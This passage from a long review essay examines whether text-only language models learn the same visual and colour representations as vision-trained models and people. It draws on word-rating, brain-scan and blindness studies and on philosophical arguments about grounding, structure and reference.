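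Murphy and Brostow did not find this effect. They had four language models either imagine what an object would look like or describe it, and compared their vectors with those of the 19 ImageNet classifiers. The instruction to imagine changed the neighbour score by −0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero. Their use of single object names instead of captions, and of networks trained on labels instead of DINOv2, could explain the different result. The instruction to describe an object probably also elicits visual details, such as an elephant's trunk and ears, which would make the two prompts less distinct.

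### How text training prepares a model for vision

If text already provides some visual structure, a language model should later learn from images more easily. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) tested this in more than 100 controlled experiments. The researchers trained language models of five sizes on different mixtures of text, then connected them to vision encoders and trained them on visual tasks.

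One study found that text training prepares models for vision in two separable ways, for perception and for reasoning about what is in an image. The reasoning ability came mainly from code, mathematics and academic writing. It grew steadily as the models trained on more of that material, and it carried over to visual tasks.

Code and mathematics contain few descriptions of how things look. If a language model trained on them learns visual tasks quickly, the reason may be that it is good at combining facts, whether or not its vectors for objects resemble those of a vision model. Its success on visual questions is therefore weak evidence that the two models represent the visual world similarly, unless researchers test perception separately.

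## Comparisons with sighted and blind people

Sighted people are a natural standard for judging what a text-only model lacks, because they learn about the world from both language and vision. People born blind are a useful second comparison because their position is closer to a text-only model's. They can't learn about colour by looking, so most of what they know about it comes from other people.

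### Ratings of 4,442 words

Psychologists publish large collections of word ratings, called norms. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated words on scales such as pleasantness, emotional arousal, size and how easily a word brings an image to mind. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what each word refers to through six senses (including sensations inside the body) and through movements of five parts of the body.

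*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' answers on these tasks with people's, using about 4,442 words. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images. The researchers asked how much "human beings" experience something, because when they asked how much "you" experience it, the model replied that it had no body. The answers therefore reflect what a model has learned about human experience.

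The models did best on scales that involve no particular sense. For pleasantness, the rank correlation with average human ratings was 0.90 for GPT-3.5, 0.93 for GPT-4, 0.78 for PaLM and 0.87 for Gemini. Correlations were generally lower for the senses and for movement, where GPT-4's stronger results included 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm movements.

The researchers also used RSA, treating each word's ratings as its coordinates. For the two OpenAI models, similarity to individual people was only about 0.02 lower on the sensory scales than on the non-sensory ones, but about 0.21 lower on the movement scales. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower on both. The study's main finding is that agreement falls from non-sensory to sensory to movement features, but the size of the sensory drop depended heavily on the model family.

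People also disagree with each other, so the researchers checked whether a model agreed with a person less than another person did. The table gives the shortfall in standard deviations. A negative number means the model agreed with people more than people agreed with each other.

| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.17 | −0.49 |
| Ease of imagining | 1.60 | −0.71 | 2.14 | 0.61 |
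| Sight | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 0.30 | 4.85 | 4.22 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
| Foot and leg | 1.11 | 0.18 | 2.28 | 2.16 |

On this measure, every model except GPT-4 fell further short on most of the senses than on movement. So the correlations for movement are probably low partly because the human raters disagreed with each other.

### Whether images made the difference

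Xu, Peng and colleagues tested whether the image-trained models had improved most on scales related to vision. They measured how strongly people's ratings on each of the 18 scales correlated with their ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for ease of imagining and 0.01 for taste. A scale's correlation with sight explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

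One would expect that pattern if images helped. But as in the colour tests, the models may differ in more than their training on images, and Xu, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that companies disclose too little to isolate the effect of images. The table also shows changes that images don't easily explain. GPT-4 nearly eliminated the shortfall for taste and smell, while Gemini, despite its visual training, improved only slightly on sight.

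The researchers also report that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4, which they cite as further evidence that models struggle with sensory and motor features. But DeepSeek-V3 is a text-only model, so its result also suggests that a model can match GPT-4 without training on images.

Model size alone can make a very large difference to how closely a model's ratings match people's. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, five of them sensory. The text-only model Llama 3.1 had an average correlation with people on the sensory scales of −0.16 with 8 billion parameters and 0.73 with 70 billion.

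The same study included two pairs of models that were closer in size and design. The text-only Qwen3 8B scored 0.81 on the sensory scales, while Qwen3-VL 8B, which also trained on images, scored 0.30. The versions with 4 billion parameters scored 0.32 and 0.19, respectively. Adding images therefore doesn't reliably make a model's sensory ratings more human. The models in each pair also differ in other parts of their training, so the lower scores may not be due to the images.

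Results from brain recordings are also mixed. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) compared models that handle images with the language models they were based on. VisualBERT and LXMERT matched brain activity better than BERT, but LLaVA and IDEFICS2 did not match it significantly better than Llama 3 and Mistral. Training on images may improve the match more when the language model has learned less from text.

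In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the word-rating study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) accept that visual input enriches what a model learns from language. They also ask how much sensory experience language already contains. The word ratings can't settle either point until researchers train otherwise identical models with and without images.

### Concepts learned by predicting words

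A study of a text-only model's internal vectors reached a more optimistic conclusion. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B descriptions of objects and had it supply the word for each, as in a reverse dictionary. With 24 examples of the task in the prompt, the model gave exactly the right word 89% of the time. The researchers represented each object by the vector the model had formed by the end of the object's description.

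These vectors predicted many human judgements. The researchers tested 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals and speed, and the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82. The vectors also put objects into the right broad category about 91% of the time, compared with 78% for fastText's fixed word vectors.

The model's vectors did less well at predicting which of three pictured objects people had chosen as the odd one out. They were right 52% of the time. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and no method could exceed about 68% because people disagree with each other. The predictions were least accurate when people had relied on colour or texture.

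The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. One title says that models fail to recover sensory features, and the other says that human-like concepts emerge from predicting language, but both studies found weaknesses in sensory knowledge. People often write about a cheetah's speed, but they seldom need to describe the exact look of its coat, which is also harder to put into words.

### Captions and the visual cortex

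Text-only models can also predict how the brain responds to pictures. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025) used brain scans of eight people who had looked at thousands of photographs. The researchers used MPNet, a text-only model, to turn captions written by other people into vectors. They then fitted a linear formula that predicted activity at each point in the brain from the caption's vector.

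The formula worked across much of the visual system, especially in its higher-level areas. Its predictions matched a viewer's brain activity almost as closely as the average activity of the other seven viewers did. It also worked on invented sentences. For a sentence about a smiling man, it predicted more activity in areas that respond to people, and for one about a landscape, it predicted more in areas that respond to places.

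Doerig and colleagues next found that vectors for whole captions matched brain activity better than vectors for lists of the objects in the picture, and better than the average of the vectors for the caption's separate words. The model was evidently combining information from several words. Grammar contributed little, though, because scrambling the word order hardly changed MPNet's vectors.

The results are good evidence that higher visual areas organise scenes in ways that language also captures. They are weaker evidence of what a text-only model knows about vision, because people who had seen the photographs had already put the visual detail into words.

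*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) found that machine-written captions often predicted brain activity better than the human-written captions used in earlier work. The captioning models, like the human writers, had access to the pictures.

The match was also weaker for the earliest stages of vision. Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that their text-only model predicted some activity even in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. But vectors based on people's similarity judgements explained more of the activity in V1 and V2 that the language model's vectors missed. The largest differences between the two sets of vectors involved colour, followed by texture and shape, much like the model's errors in the odd-one-out test.

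Model size can inflate measured similarity between models and brains, as it does between models. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies and concluded that they support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, partly because larger models tend to match the brain better. But when one of those studies compared trained models with untrained ones that had vectors of the same length, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

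### Rating a feature and mentioning it

A model that can identify a word's sensory associations may not bring them up as people do. Chlapanis and colleagues tested this by asking the 21 models to list four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. Given the word "art", for example, a person might mention a colourful painting or a feeling of awe. They sorted the answers into four kinds: sensory or motor, emotional or internal, social, and purely verbal. They checked whether models and people gave each kind of answer for the same words.

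The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did. They mentioned sensory and motor properties about as often as people did, but for different words. A second experiment with 236 other abstract words gave similar results: the best model scored 0.36, compared with 0.91 between groups of people. The models did somewhat better on concrete words, scoring between 0.29 and 0.53.

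The same models did much better when the researchers asked them to rate words directly. The best average correlation with human ratings was 0.76, and several models exceeded 0.85 on the sensory scales. The paper gives the human maximum as 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another, so the best model is either somewhat below people or nearly level with them. Self-motion remained a weakness, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.69.

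The contrast between rating and listing is real, but the gap of 0.37 to 0.97 overstates how unusual the models are. The human figures compare averages over whole groups, in which individual quirks cancel out. Ten answers from one model are more like one person answering ten times. If two individuals have a correlation of $r_1$, two groups of $N$ people have a correlation of

$$r_N=\frac{N\,r_1}{1+(N-1)\,r_1}$$

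In the second experiment, about 30 people responded to each word and $r_N$ was 0.91, which gives an $r_1$ of about 0.25. The correlation between one person and a group is $\sqrt{r_1 r_N}$, or about 0.48. It would be somewhat higher if that person answered ten times. The best model's 0.36 is lower than 0.48, but much closer to it than to 0.91.

A lack of training images doesn't explain the gap either. Fifteen of the 21 models were trained on images, yet the two with the highest scores in the first experiment, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 8B, were text-only. Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that training a model to predict words from their context encourages verbal associations, which would affect both kinds of model.

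### What people born blind know about appearance

Many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Marina Bedny and others in which blind and sighted adults judged the similarity of visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse". The two groups' judgements were virtually indistinguishable.

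Blind people's knowledge of particular colours is less complete. Kim, Bedny and colleagues tested what 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people knew about the appearance of animals, with tasks such as ordering them by size and sorting them by colour. Blind and sighted people agreed well on size, shape and skin texture but least on colour, according to the summary in *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* (Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues, 2024).

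This is surprising if blind people learn about appearance mainly from direct statements, because "crows are black" is easy to say. Kim and colleagues suggested that blind people rely more on inference. Someone who knows that birds have feathers can infer that crows do, but can't infer in the same way that crows are black. Inference may have helped the blind participants with sharks. According to the news site Inverse, 55% of them said that sharks have scales, compared with 20% of the sighted participants. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

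Word statistics could also explain part of the pattern. Anceresi and colleagues describe a reanalysis in which vectors built from word co-occurrence predicted blind and sighted people's judgements about animals. The vectors predicted judgements of colour less well than judgements of shape, and predicted colour judgements only for the blind group. In their own study, words with many close neighbours in such a vector space were easier for both groups to recognise, but the advantage was larger for blind people. This difference between the groups was only just significant, with about 20 people in each.

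Blind people understand how colour works better than they know the colours of particular things. The National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) reports that, in a later study by Bedny's group, people born blind understood why two bananas are likely to be the same colour, which doesn't require knowing that bananas are yellow.

Sight also affects associations between senses. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, asked 46 people who had become blind before the age of three, and 46 sighted people, which of the two colours is heavier. The published statistics imply that 42 sighted people and 31 blind people chose red. Both groups chose red more often than chance would predict, so blind people must have picked up the association without seeing colours. The association was significantly weaker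 in the blind group.

Blind and sighted people differed clearly only on the question about colour. When asked whether a boulder is sour or sweet, slightly more blind people than sighted people chose "sour", although the difference wasn't significant, so blind people's associations weren't weaker in general. The colour result shows that experience matters, but it comes from a single question with two possible answers, so it gives only a rough idea of how much.

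The most direct comparison with the language models comes from a Dutch study, *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* (Speed, Poort and colleagues, 2025), in which 17 early-blind and 17 sighted people did a rating task based on the Lancaster norms. They rated how strongly "people" experience each of 100 things through each sense. Xu, Peng and colleagues had asked the models a similar question about "human beings". Ratings for sight averaged 4.09 out of 5 in the blind group and 4.36 in the sighted group, but the difference wasn't significant. Blind people rated touch higher than sighted people did, at 3.35 compared with 2.74.

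So someone who has never seen an apple can report correctly that people experience apples mainly by sight. When a language model succeeds on the same kind of question, it shows that it has learned about the role of vision in human life, which people can learn without seeing. The ratings for touch suggest that personal experience still affects answers to questions about people in general.

### Two kinds of colour knowledge in the brain

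Brain scans can reveal differences between sighted and blind people who give similar answers. *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (Wang, Men and colleagues, 2020) compared how the brains of sighted people and people blind from birth or early life represent knowledge about colour. According to a summary in *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind* (Lu, Wang and Bi, 2023), a region at the back of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, represented the colours of objects only in sighted people. Another region, in the upper part of the anterior temporal lobe, represented them in both groups.

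*Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain* draws on such studies to propose that people store knowledge in two forms, one derived from the senses and one from language. A sighted person who knows that roses are red would have both, and a person born blind would have only the form derived from language. If that is right, two people can give the same answer about roses while relying on partly different representations.

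The two forms aren't independent, though. Neuroscience News' *Color Knowledge Tied to Language-Visual Brain Circuitry* summarises a study of 33 stroke patients and 35 people without strokes. Stronger connections between language regions and the visual cortex were associated with clearer representations of object colour in the visual cortex and better answers about colour. Neither damage to visual regions nor trouble recognising colours explained this. The paper makes a stronger claim in its title, *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection with the language system*.

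Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, found knowledge of object colour in monkeys, which have no developed language system, so not every brain needs language for it. Vision can most likely establish such knowledge without words, and in people language then probably helps to maintain or organise it.

Blind people also treat visual words differently from abstract ones. In *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*, Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues (2018) scanned people born blind as they processed words for things they can't perceive, such as "rainbow", things they can, such as "rain", which they can feel and hear, and abstract concepts, such as "justice". According to Campbell and colleagues, brain activity for the visual words differed from activity for both other kinds.

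### How far a blind person resembles a text-only model

Blind people are a poor substitute for text-only models because sight is the only sense they lack. They can learn an apple's shape and size by touch, and its ripeness by taste and smell. They can feel the heat of an object that others describe as red-hot. When blind people learn that a colour is "warm", they already connect the word with something they have felt.

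Blind children also learn language in conversation. A blind child can ask about the colour of the cup in her hand, and someone who sees the cup can answer or correct her. Ordinary next-word training includes no such exchanges. But touch and conversation evidently don't remove every early difference between blind and sighted children. Campbell and colleagues compared 36 blind toddlers with sighted children who had equally large vocabularies, and the blind children said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see".

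*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains that the brain also adapts: in people born blind, the part of the cortex that normally handles vision responds to language and other kinds of thinking. Researchers therefore can't treat a blind person as a sighted person without visual input.

Studies of blindness show that people can learn how colours relate without seeing them. They don't establish that text alone is enough, because no blind participant learned from text alone. The models' advantage is the amount of text they train on. Xu, Peng and colleagues cite an estimate that models like GPT-3 train on as much as a person could read in 20,000 years. A model may need that much text to learn what a blind person learns from a few years of touching things and talking about them.

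## Whether sharing a structure means sharing its content

A person born blind can learn from conversation that orange lies between red and yellow, and when she says "orange" she is talking about the colour. A text-only model can also place its vector for "orange" between those for "red" and "yellow". Whether that vector is about the colour too is a question about its content, meaning what it represents. One argument for saying that text-only and vision-trained models have the same content has two premises and a conclusion:

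1. The relations among a system's representations fix what those representations are about.
2. Text-only and vision-trained models share those relations.
3. Therefore, their representations are about the same things.

The evidence supports the second premise only for broad categories. If relations fixed content exactly, any difference in relations would be a difference in content. But people can discuss the same colour even though no two of them connect "orange" with exactly the same ideas. A defender therefore needs a looser version, in which similar relations give similar content, and the two kinds of model would then share only coarse content. The first premise matters more, because if it is false, even a perfect alignment score wouldn't show what either model's representations are about.

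### Meaning from relations

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) defends a form of the first premise called conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept's meaning comes mainly from how it interacts with other concepts. One of its examples is the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see or consist only of a barcode, so its usual appearance can't be what the word means. Stamps instead share a role: someone pays for one and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. Other words, such as "justice", don't refer to any object.

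A model could learn these roles from text because the people who wrote it used the same concepts. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity produces.

The theory works better for concepts like stamps than for colours, since how orange looks is a large part of what people know about it. Piantadosi and Hill accept that a system without the relevant senses lacks parts of a concept's role, such as physical appearance, and that extra senses would enrich its concepts. They treat reference, the connection between a word and the thing it picks out, as one optional part of the role. Their theory therefore supports the claim that text-only models capture some meaning, but not that they capture the same meaning as vision-trained models.

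Conceptual roles also include inferences. Part of the role of "stamp" is that if something is a stamp, somebody probably paid for it. RSA and the neighbour score measure only how close the vectors are. "Hot" and "cold" occur in similar sentences, so a model may place them close together, but they lead to opposite conclusions about touching a stove. Two models could therefore have the same similarity structure but draw different inferences.

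Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that text-only models can capture the essential parts of meaning, but thinks only experiments on their internal workings can settle the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

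### The octopus and the dictionary

Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known case against the idea that meaning can be learned from text alone, in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what someone intends to communicate by it, which usually concerns something outside language. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns to predict the replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers.

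The octopus copes with small talk. Then the remaining speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, and later she begs for help against a bear when all she has is some sticks. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail at these requests because it can't connect "coconut" or "stick" with anything. They tried the bear problem on GPT-2, and its reply, "You're not going to get away with this!", didn't suggest any way to use the sticks.

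Their prediction about conversation has not held up well. *The Vector Grounding Problem* noted in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to questions of this kind, and models have improved greatly since. But part of the argument doesn't depend on conversation. The octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, however well it talked about coconuts.

Bender and Koller also describe a learner with huge collections of text and photographs, but no information about which words go with which photographs. They argue that it couldn't learn what the words refer to. The unpaired matching by Schnaus and colleagues comes close to this set-up, and for some small sets of categories it matched every word to the right pictures. Structure therefore carries some information about which word belongs to which kind of thing. Matching words to categories is still far from what Bender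 and Koller asked for, which included counting the jumping dogs in a photograph. The matching also needed a vision model and an algorithm to compare it with the language model, and a text-only model has neither.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a similar difficulty in 1990, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words. In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) applies this point to ChatGPT by distinguishing direct grounding, which comes from sensing and handling things, from indirect grounding, which comes from verbal descriptions. Someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description, but only because she already has direct grounding for some of the words in it.

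Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2025) make the same complaint about colour in *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*. They argue that for a language model, "red" is only a word that occurs near others such as "apple", "sunrise", "wine" and "communist", whereas people thinking of a red apple partly reactivate the experience of seeing one. If meaning requires that kind of reactivation, no text-only model captures the meaning of "red", whatever its similarity structure. But conceptual role theorists deny that meaning requires it.

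### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that outside objects cause our perceptions and that we can know only the structure of those objects. Demopoulos and Friedman write in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* that the book marked his rejection of phenomenalism, the view that physical objects are only patterns of experience. The mathematician Max Newman objected in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that knowing only the structure amounts to knowing almost nothing.

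Take a model with three vectors, $a$, $b$ and $c$, where $b$ lies between the other two. Suppose this is all we know, and we want to work out what the vectors represent. Here are three candidates:

| Vector | Usual reading | Relabelled colours | Unrelated things |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | red | orange | a teapot |
| $b$ | orange | red | Norway |
| $c$ | yellow | yellow | the number 7 |

The usual reading fits because orange lies between red and yellow in colour. The second, relabelled reading seems wrong because red doesn't lie between orange and yellow. But we haven't yet required the relation in the world to be similarity of colour. We can invent a relation, "tween", and stipulate that red is tween orange and yellow and that nothing else is tween anything. The second reading then fits. If we instead stipulate that only Norway is tween anything, and that it is tween the teapot and the number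 7, the third reading fits.

Three colours can be assigned to three vectors in six ways. If the assignment has to preserve which colour actually lies between the other two, only two of the six fit, the usual one and its mirror image with red and yellow exchanged. If any relation among the colours counts, all six fit, and so does every other set of three things. Newman's theorem generalises this to any collection of things and any structure its size allows, since there are always relations that give the collection that structure. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that when any relation counts, we can discover only how many items the world contains.

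The objection doesn't show that a text-only model and a vision-trained one differ in content. But if structure were all they had, the vector for "orange" in either model would be no more about orange than about Norway, so sharing a structure wouldn't mean sharing any particular content.

### Natural relations and lopsided structures

*Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2023) makes the obvious reply, which is to rule out invented relations like "tween". The study compared text-only models' word vectors with brain scans of people taking in the same words, and used about 950 examples to fit a map from one to the other. For the best models, the right word was among the ten closest to the mapped scan up to about 25% of the time. Chance was under 1% for the larger vocabulary, and fastText's fixed word vectors reached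 less than 7%. The study used nearness between vectors as the relation for both models and brains, so nobody had invented a relation to make the structures fit. The paper adds that Newman himself suggested excluding invented relations.

The reply shows that a match between two sets of vectors can be a real discovery, but it helps less in explaining what the vectors are about. A model's vectors and a brain scan both consist of numbers, so the same measure of distance applies to both. Colours themselves don't come with a measure of distance, and CIELAB supplies one based on human perception. Treating perceived similarity as the right relation for colours therefore adds human vision to the account, so content no longer comes from structure alone.

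Knowing the actual distances narrows the possibilities further. In the row of tiles used earlier to illustrate co-occurrence, red and orange were 0.39 apart, orange and blue 1.38, and red and blue 1.69. Only one of the six ways of assigning these colours to the vectors preserves all three distances. The mirror image fails because orange is much closer to red than to blue. When a structure is lopsided like this, the distances can be enough to identify each item without labels, which is how Kawakita and colleagues could match colours between people and GPT-4.

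But those researchers had already decided that both sets of items were colours. Three towns 39, 138 and 169 kilometres apart have the same proportions as the tiles, so we can't tell from the distances whether the vectors represent colours or towns. A larger structure makes such coincidences much less likely. If "orange" also has the right connections with fruit, sunsets and traffic cones, hardly anything other than orange will fit all of them.

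Anders Søgaard, who co-wrote the brain study, is a prominent defender of this approach. As Williams (2025) notes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Søgaard has used structural correspondence to answer the octopus argument. In the brain study, he and his colleagues point out that structural similarity is enough to build a bilingual dictionary or match words with images, and they take this to suggest that it plays a part in grounding. That is reasonable as a claim about evidence, since a rich enough structure may let an observer work out what a model's vectors correspond to. But it doesn't follow that the structure makes the vectors represent those things, just as a fingerprint's match with a finger doesn't make it a statement about its owner.

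### Structures that a model uses

The brain study gives a second reply to Newman, which it traces to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. On this reply, structural similarity can ground content if the system uses the relations. Williams develops the reply with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in colour and the pattern of colours happens to match something outside the brain. Nothing in the brain responds to the colour of its neurons, so the pattern represents nothing.

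Williams sets two conditions. Later processing has to respond to the relations in question, and the match with the world has to help explain why the system succeeds at its task. On the first condition, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that some language models answer questions about capital cities by adding a particular vector to the one for the country. When they added the vector that turns Poland into Warsaw to the one for China, the model moved towards "Beijing". Across many such cases, the intervention had no effect 37% of the time. This is evidence that models use certain differences between vectors, but a model could do that without using the overall similarity that the convergence studies measure.

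The second condition is harder to test because text-only models' colour vectors match both how colours look and how people use colour words. A model may succeed only because of the match with usage, in which case the match with colours is a side effect. Williams suggests changing the vectors so that they fit the world better and usage worse, or the reverse, and checking which change helps the model more. The test needs cases where usage and the world differ. For example, "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with the country's capital, "Canberra". For colour, researchers could use words that are common in fixed phrases, such as "black" in "Black Death".

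The standard for judging a model's answers depends on how it was trained. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had written about it yet. "Warsaw" would be the wrong answer if someone asked for Poland's capital, but it would still be the best prediction of the next word. Williams argues that a model trained only to predict text should be judged by how well it predicts. Chen and colleagues moved GPT-Neo's internal coordinates for cities and scored its answers by whether they were true. They also varied only how closely these coordinates matched real geography, so their experiment can't show whether the model relied on geography or on word statistics. Williams concludes that text-only models could in principle represent the world through structure, but that nobody has established whether they do.

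### Reference through the people who wrote the text

A causal connection could also determine what a representation is about. The word "orange" refers to the color orange partly because people have called orange things "orange" for centuries. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that Newman's objection extends to every causal theory of perception, so adding causes may not be enough. If "causes" is just another relation in a description, someone could reinterpret it like the others. The usual reply is that the causal link between orange things and the word exists whether or not anyone describes it.

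In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière use this idea to argue that some text-only models do represent the world. They first distinguish five things that people call grounding.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects |
|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing in the world that it is about |
| Sensorimotor | A word or concept and representations from the senses or movement |
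| Relational | A word and other words |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding of what they are discussing |
| Epistemic | A word and stored information, such as a database entry |

Only referential grounding connects representations to the world. The other kinds connect representations to each other, which doesn't explain how any of them came to be about anything. This applies to Harnad's direct grounding too, if it only connects a word with an image in the same system. Mollo and Millière imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network trained to predict those recordings. The network would have excellent sensorimotor grounding, but it would learn from records of other people's contact with the world, just as a language model does. They conclude that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding.

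On their account, a text-only model can be causally connected to the world through the people who wrote its training text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think and talk about it because they learned the word through a chain of speakers going back to people who have handled it. A language model is one more link in that chain. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar argument by Mandelkern and Linzen. People who have never seen the Andromeda galaxy can refer to it because they belong to a community that uses the name, and models trained on that community's writing may be able to refer to it too.

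Being part of the chain can't be enough, since a photocopier also passes on the word "uranium". Mollo and Millière therefore add that the system must have learned a task it can fail by getting the world wrong. Predicting the next word doesn't meet this requirement, because a prediction is judged against the actual next word, not the facts. But many models have further training in which people reward truthful answers and penalise false ones. Mollo and Millière argue that this gives a model the function of describing the world correctly, so a false answer counts as a misrepresentation. They think a few worked examples in a prompt can sometimes have the same effect temporarily.

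This condition excludes some of the models in the convergence studies. The LLaMA and OpenLLaMA models that Huh and colleagues compared with vision models were trained only to predict text. Mollo and Millière's main argument therefore applies better to chatbots than to the models whose similarity structure researchers have measured most often.

If reference comes through writers, the original argument fails even if its conclusion is true. Two people with very different beliefs about uranium still refer to the same metal. Similarly, a text-only model could represent oranges because of what people wrote about them, and a vision-trained model could do so because oranges reflected light into cameras. Both would then represent the same fruit even if their representations had no neighbours in common.

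Reference is also a modest achievement, and Mollo and Millière don't claim that any model understands language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain from referential grounding if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding determines what a state is about, so that the state can be right or wrong. How much the system understands about that thing is a separate question, and relations among concepts may matter a great deal to the answer. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* similarly allows that structure may not be sufficient for content but can be combined with other conditions.

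### Colour experience as a place in a structure

Some philosophers apply a structural account to experience as well as meaning. On quality-space theories, an experience is of red, rather than green or blue, because of its place in a structure of similarities. It is close to the experience of orange, farther from that of yellow, and so on. If that were the whole account, a text-only model whose colour vectors had the right structure would have colour experiences.

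Present models wouldn't qualify on a strict reading, because they match human judgements of colour similarity only loosely, and least well for fine differences. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that a model sees colours, because a printed table of people's similarity ratings has exactly the right structure and nobody thinks the table sees them. Similarly, a person born blind could memorise the whole table and know every relation between the colours without having the experience of seeing them.

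Defenders therefore add conditions, such as requiring the structure to hold among perceptual states, which excludes the table and the blind person's knowledge. In David Rosenthal's version, the structure comes from a creature's ability to tell stimuli apart. Researchers find which lights a creature can barely tell apart, build a space from those small differences, and assign each mental quality a place in it according to the discriminations that quality makes possible.

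A text-only model doesn't meet this condition for colour, because no light reaches it. It can distinguish the hex codes #9B081A and #9B091A, but so can any program that compares strings. If that counted as discriminating colours, the condition would exclude almost nothing. A vision-trained model does better, since its states differ when the pixels differ. But a simple light sensor's states also differ with the light it receives, which suggests that discrimination isn't enough for experience either. Rosenthal accepts this, and holds that a state can have a mental quality without being conscious. It becomes conscious only when the creature is aware of being in it. Harnad similarly separates grounding from feeling. He argues that even if a robot could do everything people do, that would leave open why any of it should feel like something.

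Symmetry is another problem for the purely structural version. A hypothetical creature might see four colours, equally spaced around a circle in the order red, yellow, green, blue, with more similar colours closer together. The four names can be assigned to the four points in 24 ways, and 8 of these (four rotations and four reflections) keep every distance the same. One reflection swaps red and green and leaves yellow and blue where they are. If the creature's experiences of red and green were swapped like this, it would still make all the same similarity judgements.

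A quality-space theorist could reply that the experiences are nothing more than their places, so exchanging them changes nothing. But all four places on this circle are alike, since each has two neighbours at a distance of 1.41 and one opposite at a distance of 2. A description of red's place is therefore equally true of green's, so the structure determines that there are four different qualities but not which of them is red.

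Human colour space is more irregular. For instance, the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so swapping the two would disturb other relations. Enough irregularity could give every colour a unique place, so that no swap would preserve the similarities. That still wouldn't show that whatever occupies the place of red in another system is an experience of red, because a table can reproduce the irregularities too.

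## What functional role sensing adds

Putting a tomato in front of a printed table of colour similarities doesn't change the table. A functionalist can explain that the table doesn't see red because red things cause no state in it. A text-only model may be in a similar position, however well its colour vectors match those of a vision-trained model.

### Relations among states are only part of a role

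In *What is Functionalism?*, the philosopher Ned Block (1996) explains functional roles with a machine that tracks whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. The machine has two states, S1 and S2. If it receives a 1 in S1, it outputs "Odd" and switches to S2. If it receives a 1 in S2, it outputs "Even" and switches back. Being in S1 consists only of having these relations to inputs, outputs and S2, so the machine could be built from either gears or transistors.

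If S1 is 0 volts and S2 is 5 volts, the distance between them is 5 volts. This distance isn't enough to identify which state leads to "Odd", and it would be the same in a machine with no input or output.

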